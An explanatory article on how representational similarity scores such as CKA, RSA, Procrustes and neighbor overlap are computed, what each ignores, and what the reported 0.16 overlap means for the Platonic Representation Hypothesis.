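# Measuring whether models trained on different objectives share a representation: similarity scores and what their values mean

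## The claim that models converge, and the score of 0.16 behind it

Representational similarity is how similarly two neural networks encode the same inputs. To measure it, researchers run both networks on one set of inputs, record their internal activations, and compute a score, usually with a maximum of 1. These scores matter most in the debate over whether networks trained for different tasks on different data converge, meaning that they end up encoding the world alike. The best-known evidence for convergence is a score that rises as models improve, though it reached only 0.16 in the original study.

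A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a caption, and computes a list of numbers. Each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces the output. The list that a layer produces for one input is a vector, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Each position in the list is a neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) puts these vectors in a table with n rows and D columns, one row for each input and one column for each neuron in the layer. A model with thirty layers has thirty such tables for the same inputs, so anyone comparing two models also has to decide which layers to compare.

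The numbers in the table depend on the training objective, which is the quantity a model is trained to optimise. Language models such as LLaMA predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A masked autoencoder fills in hidden patches of an image. DINOv2, a vision model that appears in most of this literature, learns to match different crops of one photograph, and CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. None of these objectives determines which neuron should respond to what.

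Comparing two models neuron by neuron fails, partly because they often represent an input with different numbers of neurons. The base-size DINOv2 uses 768, while many language models use several thousand. Even when the numbers match, neuron 12 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Two representations can also differ by a rotation. Suppose a model with two neurons represents a dog as (1, 0), a wolf as (0.8, 0.6) and a truck as (−0.6, 0.8). Rotating the plane a quarter turn clockwise moves the dog to (0, −1), the wolf to (0.6, −0.8) and the truck to (0.8, 0.6). The first neuron now responds most to the truck instead of the dog, but the distances between the three points are unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a score should treat the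 original and rotated models as identical, since training by gradient descent from the usual random starting points is equally likely to produce any orientation.

Their remedy was to compare relations among inputs. For each model, one computes how similar every input is to every other input, which gives an n-by-n table whatever the number of neurons, and then compares the two tables. In the example above, the inner product is 0.8 for dog and wolf, −0.6 for dog and truck, and 0 for wolf and truck in both models, so the tables match perfectly. The same method can compare a vision model with a language model, even though they cannot take the same input. One gives images to the vision model and their captions to the language model, then checks whether images that lie close together have captions that also lie close together.

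### The hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives, data and modalities (the kinds of input they take) differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the paper's analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and events in the world cast them. The hypothesis claims both that strong models come to represent inputs alike and that what they come to share reflects the statistics of the world. A similarity score can only bear on the first claim, because two models could in principle agree perfectly on something that has little to do with reality.

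Huh and colleagues offered three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the range of likely representations further.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Take a learner that sees pairs of observations, some of which occurred close together in time and some of which came together at random, and let it learn vectors whose inner product tells the two kinds of pair apart. At the optimum, the inner product of the vectors for observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

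$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where P(a,b) is the probability of seeing a and b together and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of seeing each at all. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information: how much more often two things occur together than they would by accident. Now assume that every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one text, and that each image or text belongs to exactly one event. The probabilities are then the same for images, for texts and for the events themselves. An image learner and a text learner must therefore arrive at the same table of inner products.

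The argument depends heavily on the one-to-one assumption, which real captions violate. The word "apple" doesn't specify whether the apple is red or green, but a photograph shows which. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that when the inputs carry different information, the shared information limits how high agreement can rise. In their preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did raise the agreement between language and vision models. Another gap is that the theorem covers a family of contrastive learners, while the language models in the experiments predict the next token. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that even perfect next-token prediction determines a model's representation only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it need not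 preserve inner products. Whether actual language and vision models agree therefore has to be measured.

### The two experiments

Both experiments used neighbor overlap. Each image has ten nearest neighbors among the other images according to model A, and ten according to model B. The score is the fraction of neighbors that the two lists share, averaged over all images. It ranges from 0, when the lists never share a neighbor, to 1, when they are always identical. In the cross-modal case, model B's neighbors are captions, and a neighbor counts as shared when an image on one list is paired with a caption on the other.

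In the vision experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes. They also tested each model on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and plotted the average overlap within each group. The average overlap was higher in groups whose models solved more tasks.

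Of the 78 models, 17 were vision transformers trained with a mix of objectives: classification, filling in masked patches, DINO-style matching, and CLIP. One was an untrained network. The other 60 were ResNets, an older kind of image network, all trained with contrastive objectives and differing mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Because the models varied mostly in their training data, the experiment is better evidence that competent vision models resemble each other than that the objective makes no difference.

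The language-vision experiment is the one people usually cite. It used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, again with ten neighbors. The language models were next-token predictors from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, in several sizes. The vision models were transformers of various sizes from five groups: ImageNet classifiers, masked autoencoders, DINOv2, CLIP, and CLIP models further trained as classifiers. Each image was represented by the vector at the transformer's class token, which summarizes the whole image, and each caption by the average of its tokens' vectors.

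Nobody knew in advance which layers of the two networks might agree, so they scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other and kept the highest score. This raises the score expected by chance, because the highest of several hundred scores will be above a typical one. Searching every pair was still sensible. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, mapped all the layer pairs for some newer models and found that the final layers never gave the highest agreement. The vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B agreed most at layers 21 and 30, respectively.

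Huh and colleagues plotted the resulting overlap against how well each language model predicts text, measured as 1 minus bits per byte. Bits per byte is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text, so a higher score means better prediction. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighborhoods matched those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. More capable vision models also matched better. CLIP, whose training included captions, scored higher than the other vision models but lost some of that lead after further training as a classifier. In a follow-up with more recent language models, overlap with DINOv2 also rose with scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although for GSM8K the relation looked more like a sudden jump than a line.

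The upward trend is more impressive than the scores themselves. The overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of a typical image's ten nearest neighbors were also among the ten nearest neighbors of its caption. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" leaves open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

The score has not changed much in two years, even though models have improved. The same 1,024 pairs have become something of a standard. For example, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reuses them to compare 204 pairings of language and vision models.

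On this set, Balestriero and LeCun measured a score of 0.154 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model Qwen2.5-72B. Herbst and colleagues found a peak of 0.143 between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B. The highest of these recent scores, 0.184, came from a far smaller text model that Balestriero and LeCun trained with a different objective, matching several descriptions of the same image.

### Why neighbor overlap

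Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, the score introduced by Kornblith and colleagues, before turning to neighbor overlap. CKA compares the two models' full tables of similarities, and it showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They judged it too strict because it counts every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. In their example, two models may both place an orange and Bill Gates far apart, and exactly how far is perhaps of no interest. When they tested a hybrid of CKA and neighbor overlap, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbors.

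The reason is fair, but the main evidence covers only a small part of what the hypothesis claims. On the project page, Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same if their kernels, meaning their full tables of similarities, are the same. Neighbor overlap with k = 10 considers only each input's ten nearest neighbors among the 1,023 other inputs, about 1%, and ignores their order and distance. Huh and colleagues also settled on this score after another had failed to show much of a trend, so readers have reason to check whether the trend holds under other scores before relying on it.

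### Above chance, rising, or high

A score like 0.16 raises three questions that people tend to conflate: whether the agreement is above chance, whether it rises with capability, and whether it is high enough to call the representation shared. Answering one does not settle the others. If overlap within a family of models climbed from 0.02 to 0.04 as they improved, the trend could be perfectly linear, but the overlap would still be too low to call the representation shared. Models that all scored 0.9 would show no trend despite their high overlap.

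The score of 0.16 is about sixteen times the overlap expected if two models picked their ten neighbors at random, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives as about 0.0098 on 1,024 pairs. The search over layers somewhat raises the score expected by chance. Even so, the Brbic Lab at EPFL in Switzerland found that neighbor overlap between modalities stayed significant after a correction for chance, while CKA lost most of its upward trend.

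Overlap rises with language-model capability in the original data, but the pattern is less reliable in later tests. Koepke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 55 language models and found that, on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models fall so far from the original trend line that guessing their average overlap would predict better. The trend partly continues on HellaSwag and plain text prediction. Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between overlap and scores on a general-knowledge test when they measured overlap on the Wikipedia captions, and 0.66 when they used a set with careful, detailed descriptions. The upward trend seems to depend a good deal on the choice of captions and measure of capability.

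Whether 0.16 is high is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it requires something to compare with. A score can be many times above chance and still be low. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbors among 15 million images and captions, chance fell below one in a million, and the models still shared fewer than one neighbor in a hundred. A comparison with models of the same modality is more informative. On the Wikipedia set, Herbst and colleagues found overlaps of up to 0.538 between two vision models and around 0.5 between two language models. Since even models of the same modality share only about half their neighbors, 0.5 is probably a better reference point than 1. A cross-modal score of 0.143 is a little over a quarter of that.

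"Shared" can also mean that one model can use another's representations, which no similarity score measures. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models in *Plato's Key*. They took one model's internal vector for "France", rotated and rescaled it, and substituted it for another model's vector for "Germany" in a prompt about capitals, to see whether the answer changed from Berlin to Paris. Swaps of this kind worked in 41% of cases for the median pair of models, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the receiving model itself. This is strong evidence that the models share something usable, but all 12 process text, so the result doesn't show that the same is true of the pairs of language and vision models behind the 0.16.

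## How the four scores are computed and what each one ignores

Huh and colleagues found a trend with neighbor overlap that was barely visible with CKA. The scores can differ for the same two models because they depend on different parts of the geometry. Even with a handful of points on a line, two models can have nearly perfect CKA while their nearest neighbors match no better than chance, or perfect neighbor overlap but plainly different distances.

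All the scores start from the two models' tables of representations, X for model A and Y for model B, with the same n inputs in the same order. The usual first step is to centre each table by subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs from its column, so that the average representation is at the origin. From here on, X and Y are the centred tables. Model A's Gram matrix, K, is the n-by-n table of inner products between its representations of every pair of inputs. L is model B's Gram matrix.

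An invariance of a score is a change that does not affect the score. Invariances matter at least as much as the formula, because two models that differ only by such a change get a perfect score, however large the change is.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the size of each matrix:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

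Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. If we write each Gram matrix as a list of n² numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A pair of inputs raises the score when both models place the two inputs in roughly the same direction from the average, or both place them in opposite directions. Pairs far from the average count the most because they have the largest inner products.

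Kornblith and colleagues point out that one can get the same numerator by comparing neurons instead of inputs:

$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}=\|X^{\top}Y\|^2$$

The right-hand side is a sum over all pairs of one neuron from model A and one from model B. Each pair's term is the product of the two neurons' activations on each input, added up over all inputs and then squared. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so linear CKA lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 only when one centred Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

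CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or reflected, when its neurons are reordered, when the same vector is added to the representation of every input, or when all values are multiplied by one positive number. It changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Suppose model A has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and model B is a copy with the second neuron multiplied by 3. The CKA between them is 0.78, even though rescaling that one neuron would make them identical.

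Whether a score should change in that case is debatable. A network multiplies a layer's activations by the next layer's weights, so applying any invertible linear map to the activations and its inverse to those weights leaves the outputs exactly the same. Some earlier work preferred scores that stay the same under all such maps. The standard example is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of neurons in the two models that correlate best.

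Kornblith and colleagues proved that if X and Y both have as many independent columns as there are inputs, an invertible linear map can turn X into Y. A score that ignores such maps must then give X and Y the same similarity to any third model, whatever X and Y represent. Such a score would be useless with 1,024 captions and a language model of several thousand neurons. They also argued that the scale of a direction carries information, since networks trained from different random starting points tend to share the directions along which inputs vary most.

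*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) shows that training a model to predict through a linear last layer, as language models do, determines its representation only up to an invertible linear map. Two equally good language models could therefore differ by the kind of stretch that lowers CKA, and that stretch can also change the other three scores.

One variant of CKA replaces the inner product of two inputs with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ is a chosen width. A small σ gives more weight to short distances. Kornblith and colleagues found that this variant and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments. Another variant, debiased CKA, corrects the sums for the limited number of inputs and can be slightly below 0.

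### RSA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. It has three steps. Choose a measure of dissimilarity between two representations. Compute it for every pair of inputs in each model, which gives two lists of n(n−1)/2 numbers, or 523,776 numbers for 1,024 inputs. Then correlate the lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{d^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\{d^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

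Pearson RSA correlates the dissimilarities directly. Spearman RSA ranks the dissimilarities in each list from the closest pair to the farthest, then correlates the ranks. Both scores range from −1 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), the paper behind the Brbic Lab's result on calibrated scores, uses the Spearman version.

The invariances of RSA depend partly on the dissimilarity measure. Euclidean distance does not change when a representation is rotated or shifted. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, does not change under a rotation but can change under a shift, because the angle is measured from the origin. Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation of two vectors across neurons, can change even under a rotation, because it subtracts each vector's average over its neurons, and that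 average depends on the orientation of the axes. Two scores reported as "RSA" may therefore have different invariances.

RSA's other invariances come from the correlation. Pearson RSA stays the same if one multiplies all dissimilarities by a positive number or adds a constant to all of them. Spearman RSA uses only the ranking of input pairs by dissimilarity, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing function applied to the whole list, such as squaring every distance or compressing the long ones until they are barely longer than the short ones.

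Pearson RSA and CKA are closely related, although their formulas look different. Subtracting the row and column averages from a table of squared distances, adding back the overall average, and multiplying by −1/2 gives the centred Gram matrix that CKA uses. CKA therefore compares two tables of squared distances after removing row and column averages, while Pearson RSA on squared distances removes only one overall average. This can make the scores differ slightly. For example, if three inputs have squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 2, 3 and 4 in the other, Pearson RSA is exactly 1, while CKA is 0.988.

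### The Procrustes score

Procrustes analysis tries to lay one cloud of points on top of the other. Centre both tables, divide each by its overall size ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖, and then rotate or reflect one cloud until the summed squared distance between matching points is as small as possible. If the models have different numbers of neurons, columns of zeros make up the difference. Nobody has to search for the best rotation, because the singular value decomposition of XᵀY gives it directly. The smallest achievable sum is 2 minus twice the following number, which serves as the score:

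$$\mathrm{Procrustes}=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_*}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}$$

The notation ‖·‖∗ means the sum of the singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the two models vary together along one pair of matched directions. The score runs from 0 to 1. Like linear CKA, it ignores rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform rescaling, and it reaches 1 in the same cases.

CKA and the Procrustes score can differ considerably when they are below 1. CKA's numerator sums the squares of the singular values, while the Procrustes numerator sums the values themselves. If the models share two directions, one with a tenth of the other's variance, the weaker direction contributes a tenth as much as the stronger one to the Procrustes numerator but a hundredth as much to CKA's. For the copied model with one stretched neuron, the Procrustes score is 0.89 and CKA is 0.78.

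Definitions of the Procrustes score also vary, so readers need to know which one produced a given value. Gröger and colleagues skip the division by overall size. They divide the distance left after the best rotation by ‖Y‖ and subtract the result from 1. Their score is 1 for a perfect fit but can be negative, and it changes when one model's activations are uniformly larger than the other's.

### Neighbor overlap and its hybrid with CKA

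Write N_A(i) for the set of input i's k nearest neighbors in model A, leaving out i itself, and N_B(i) for the same set in model B. As a formula, neighbor overlap is then:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1, so the closest input is also the one with the largest inner product.

Neighbor overlap ignores more than any of the other scores. It depends only on which k inputs are nearest to each input, not on their order, their distances, or anything about the inputs outside that set. Applying a different increasing function to the distances from each input does not change the score. A city map that shows the center ten times too large and the suburbs ten times too small could still have perfect neighbor overlap with an accurate map, as long as each place kept the same nearest places.

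The score is very sensitive to changes at the boundary between an input's kth and (k+1)th nearest neighbors. If those two neighbors are almost equally far away, a tiny change in distance swaps them and lowers the input's overlap by 1/k. Even a huge change in distance has no effect if it doesn't move a neighbor across this boundary. The choice of k sets the boundary, so overlaps at k = 1 and k = 100 measure different things.

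The hybrid that Huh and colleagues tested is called CKNNA, for centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment. It keeps the products from CKA but adds them up only over pairs that are close in both models:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{S(K,L)}{\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}},\qquad S(K,L)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

The indicator αᵢⱼ is 1 when input j is among the k nearest neighbors of input i in both models, and 0 otherwise. When k is large enough that every input is a neighbor of every other, CKNNA becomes CKA, apart from the terms that pair an input with itself. Replacing each product K_ij L_ij with 1 turns the numerator into n times k times the neighbor overlap. CKNNA therefore depends on how similar the shared neighbors are, which neighbor overlap ignores. CKNNA leaves out pairs that are not neighbors in both models, except for their small effect on the averages used in centring.

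### Near-perfect CKA with the wrong neighbors

Suppose each model has a single neuron, so that it places every input on a line. Model A places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 100. Model B also places the fourth input at 100, but it places the first three at 0, 1 and 3 in a different order.

| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest neighbor in A | Nearest neighbor in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | b | c |
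| b | 1 | 0 | a | c |
| c | 3 | 1 | b | b |
| d | 100 | 100 | c | a |

Both models have an average position of 26. Centring gives −26, −25, −23 and 74 in model A, and −23, −26, −25 and 74 in model B. Multiply the positions input by input and the products sum to 7,299. The squares sum to 7,306 in each model. With one neuron apiece, XᵀY is a single number, so CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two sets of positions:

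$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{7299^2}{7306\times 7306}\approx 0.998$$

The Procrustes score is the same correlation without the square, 7,299/7,306, or about 0.999. On a line, the only possible "rotation" is a flip, which doesn't help here. Gröger and colleagues' version gives 0.956, because the points remain a total of √14 apart, which is about 4% of ‖Y‖.

For RSA, list the distances for the pairs ab, ac, bc, ad, bd and cd. They are 1, 3, 2, 100, 99 and 97 in model A, and 3, 2, 1, 97, 100 and 99 in model B. Pearson RSA is 0.999, since both lists consist of three tiny numbers followed by three large ones. The ranks tell the pairs apart better: 1, 3, 2, 6, 5, 4 against 3, 2, 1, 4, 6, 5. The squared differences between ranks sum to 12, and the usual formula for Spearman's correlation gives

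$$1-\frac{6\times 12}{6\,(6^2-1)}\approx 0.66$$

Only input c has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so neighbor overlap at k = 1 is 0.25. Each input has three possible neighbors, so neighbors chosen at random would match a third of the time on average. The score therefore shows no sign of agreement beyond chance, though with only four inputs the difference between 0.25 and 0.33 is not statistically meaningful.

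CKA is high because of input d, which lies so far out that it moves the average to 26 and leaves a, b and c close together, about 25 units to the left of it. Shuffling those three barely changes CKA because their distances from the average are so large. Without d, CKA falls from 0.998 to 0.25 and Spearman RSA drops to −0.5. The 0.998 correctly reflects that the models all represent d as unlike the rest, but they do not organise a, b and c alike.

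### Perfect neighbors with the wrong distances

Model A places six inputs at 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, so each gap is twice the one before. Model B places the same inputs at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6, so each gap is 0.1 longer than the one before. In both models, the first input's nearest neighbor is the second, and every other input's nearest neighbor is the one just before it. Neighbor overlap at k = 1 is therefore 1.

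After centering, the products of the positions sum to 123.9, and the squares sum to 703.5 in model A and 25.29 in model B. CKA is 123.9²/(703.5 × 25.29), or about 0.86. The two models agree on every nearest neighbor and on the left-to-right order of all the inputs, but the score is 0.14 below 1 because model A spreads the later inputs out while model B spaces them almost evenly.

| Score | Four inputs, one far away | Six inputs, gaps doubling in A |
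|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.998 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes score | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| Pearson RSA | 0.999 | 0.79 |
| Spearman RSA | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the four-input example, the models look more alike by CKA but less alike by neighbor overlap.

In the six-input example, the overlap also depends on k, falling from 1 to 0.75 when k rises from one neighbor to two. The two nearest neighbors of the input at 7 in model A are the inputs at 3 and 1, because the next input to the right is 8 units away. In model B, the same input has one neighbor on each side. The unscaled Procrustes score is lower still, at −3.4 when divided by the size of model B and 0.17 when divided by the size of model A, mostly because model A's values are larger.

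These are extreme cases, built to make the scores disagree. On actual models the scores often rise and fall together. Huh and colleagues computed several of them for their 78 vision models and found that most correlated highly with one another. The results were less uniform for comparisons between vision models and language models, which are central to the debate, and depended on both the score and how the vision models had been trained.

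### Which agreement implies which

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores by what information about the distances each one depends on. If one piece of information determines another, agreement on the first is a stronger criterion than agreement on the second. The paper's first proposition orders the criteria this way, assuming that no two distances within a model are exactly equal. The table below lists the criteria from strongest to weakest, and each criterion implies all those below it.

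| What the two models have in common | Score that equals 1 in exactly this case | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Procrustes score without rescaling | Rotation, reflection, shift |
| All distances, up to one common factor | Linear CKA, Procrustes score | Also the overall scale |
| All squared distances, up to a factor and an added constant | Pearson RSA on squared distances | Also a constant added to every squared distance |
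| The order of all distances | Spearman RSA on distances | Also any increasing function of all distances |
| Each input's ranking of the other inputs | Neighbor overlap at every k | Also a different increasing function for each input |
| Each input's set of k nearest neighbors | Neighbor overlap at one k | Also the order inside and outside the set |

The proposition establishes where CKA, both kinds of RSA and neighbor overlap belong. The Procrustes score belongs next to CKA because both scores reach 1 under the same condition.

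If two models match on one row of the table, they also match on every row below it. If their distances are the same, sorting those distances gives the same order. If the order of all the distances is the same, so is the order of the distances from any one input, which ranks the other inputs by how close they are to it. The first k entries of that ranking are the input's k nearest neighbors, so those are the same too.

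No row implies the one above it. Doubling all distances keeps them proportional but not equal. The triple with squared distances 1, 2, 3 in one representation and 2, 3, 4 in the other satisfies the third row but not the second. The six inputs on a line satisfy the last row at k = 1 but not the row above it, since their overlap at k = 2 is only 0.75.

Two models can differ in the overall order of distances between inputs even if, for every input, the others have the same order from nearest to farthest in both models. Shi and colleagues prove this with four points. Suppose the bottom right corner of a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high is moved 0.1 to the right in one version and 0.1 to the left in another. From each corner, the order of the other three by distance is the same in both versions. But the bottom edge is 2.1 long in the first version and 1.9 in the second, while the top edge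 is 2 in both, so the order of these two distances is reversed.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. In the rectangle example, the tree for the wider rectangle uses the top edge and the tree for the narrower one uses the bottom edge, so two representations can have the same neighbors at every k but different trees. Matching trees don't guarantee matching neighbors either. The overall order of distances determines both the neighbors and the tree.

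The gap between the order of distances and the distances themselves can be enormous. Shi and colleagues take a model whose vectors all have length 1 and replace each inner product K by exp(β(K − 1)) for some positive number β. This is an increasing function, so the order of all distances stays the same. Spearman RSA on those distances is exactly 1, and so is neighbor overlap at every k. As β grows, however, any two different inputs end up almost at right angles and almost equally far apart. CKA between the original and the distorted model then approaches

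$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{n-1}}$$

where PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the original representations vary along appreciably. With 1,024 inputs and a participation ratio of 10, the limit is about 0.1. One could therefore have perfect agreement on who is near whom, and on which of any two pairs is closer, together with a CKA that most readers would dismiss. The construction shows that this is possible, not that real pairs of models differ in this way.

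### Why a high score at the top guarantees little

CKA sits near the top of the table, so a CKA of exactly 1 implies that the neighbors at the bottom match. Shi and colleagues stress that such implications can fail when a score is slightly below 1. In the four-input example, CKA is 0.998, so the neighbors' disagreement is consistent with the ordering.

Gröger and colleagues write that global convergence implies local convergence, because matching the full geometry preserves the neighborhoods. That is correct for an exact match, which no two separately trained models reach. When the match is only close, an input is guaranteed to keep the same k nearest neighbors if the gap between its distances to its kth and (k+1)th neighbors is more than twice the largest change in any distance from that input.

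In the four-input example, input a's two nearest neighbors in model A are at distances 1 and 3, a gap of 2. The largest change in any distance from a is 3, from 100 to 97, so the gap would have to exceed 6 to guarantee that a keeps the same nearest neighbor. CKA barely changes because 3 is small relative to 100, but 3 is larger than the gap between the neighbors' distances. As an evaluation set grows, the gaps between successive neighbors shrink, and the condition becomes harder to meet.

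In practice, then, a high CKA cannot stand in for a neighbor comparison, and a high neighbor overlap cannot stand in for CKA.

### A claim at the top and evidence near the bottom

The idealised argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concludes that an image learner and a text learner end up with the same table of inner products, up to an added constant. The constant makes no difference to the geometry. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

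$$K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

so a constant added to every entry enters twice with a plus sign, is subtracted twice, and cancels. The two learners therefore agree on every distance, which is the top row of the table. The main evidence is neighbor overlap at k = 10, which is in the bottom row. Shi and colleagues make this mismatch the starting point of their paper.

Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the shared table of inner products as "just one concrete candidate" for what models converge to. Under a weaker version of the hypothesis, models come to share neighborhoods or the order of distances, and neighbor overlap would be a fair test. But that version needs a different argument, because the mathematics in the paper leads either to equal distances or to no specific conclusion.

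There is also a reasonable argument for inferring similar distances from matching neighborhoods. Shi and colleagues cite two results from 2014. Kleindessner and von Luxburg showed that if points densely fill a space of fixed, low dimension, the order of their distances nearly determines their positions, up to rotation, shift and scale. Terada and von Luxburg showed that the nearest-neighbor graph can also determine the positions in this way if the number of neighbors, k, grows suitably with the number of points. If learned representations met these conditions, two representations with matching neighborhoods everywhere could not differ much in their distances.

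These conditions are hard to meet here. Learned representations usually spread over many dimensions, 1,024 captions do not fill such a space densely, and k has stayed at 10. Most importantly, both results assume complete ordinal information, such as the full order of distances or the full neighbor graph. The models in the original study had an overlap of only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors in ten. This is partial agreement on the weakest criterion in the table, and it does not show whether the models meet any of the stricter criteria in the rows above.

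## When CKA is high or low for the wrong reason

CKA became popular because it passed a test that older scores failed. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, so layer 4 of one copy should resemble layer 4 of another more than it resembles layer 3 or layer 7. For each layer of each network, they found the most similar layer in every other network and counted how often it was the layer at the same depth.

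| Score | How often it found the corresponding layer |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, wide (σ = 0.8 of the median distance) | 99.3% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, narrow (σ = 0.2 of the median distance) | 80.6% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA, without the division by size | 22.2% |
| CCA on the main directions only (SVCCA) | 9.9% or 15.1%, depending on the version |
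| CCA with weighted directions (PWCCA) | 11.1% |
| Plain CCA | 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on the version |

The CCA scores were close to useless here, since guessing would succeed roughly one time in ten. CKA's advantage did not carry over to every architecture. On Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, all the scores found corresponding layers fairly well, and linear CKA was not the best.

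CKA also gave a correct result when Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times deeper. It indicated that more than half of the network's layers were nearly the same as the last one. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

The layer-matching test only requires the corresponding layer to score highest. A measure that gave 0.2 to that layer and 0.1 to all the others would pass, and so would one that gave 0.9 and 0.5. The test is good evidence that CKA can identify the most similar of several layers when the architecture and data are fixed. It is much weaker evidence about what a CKA of 0.6 means, or whether 0.6 for one pair of models and 0.5 for another reflects a real difference.

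### A few directions decide the score

Most of CKA's known failures come from the way it weights directions. The first principal component of a representation is the direction along which the inputs vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in terms of these components:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,w_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

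Here λᵢ is the variance along model A's ith component, and uᵢ lists the positions of the n inputs along it, scaled to length 1. For model B, μⱼ and wⱼ are defined the same way. The squared inner product of uᵢ and wⱼ is 1 if the two components arrange the inputs identically and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CKA multiplies it by both variances, so matches between the largest components dominate the score.

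CKA weights each component by the square of its variance, so it can be too high or too low as a measure of how much variance two models share. Suppose each model has one component with variance 10 and ten components with variance 1, so that the large component holds half of the total variance. If the models share only the large component, CKA is 100/110, or 0.91. If they share only the ten small components, CKA is 10/110, or 0.09. The Procrustes score is 0.5 in both cases, because the models share half of their variance.

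Koepke and colleagues tested how much this matters for vision and language models. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large set of images labelled with 1,000 classes, and had a language model write a detailed caption for each one. They then cut both models' representations down to their first few principal components and measured Spearman RSA as they added components back. The first three components carried 80% of the CKA weight. RSA between the modalities was highest with only those three, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

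The remaining components contribute to each model's geometry. Koepke and colleagues compared each truncated representation with the full representation of the same model, and agreement kept rising as they added components. RSA between models of the same modality also stayed flat, whereas it would have fallen if the added components were noise. The vision and language models seem to share a coarse layout of the photographs but organise the finer differences differently.

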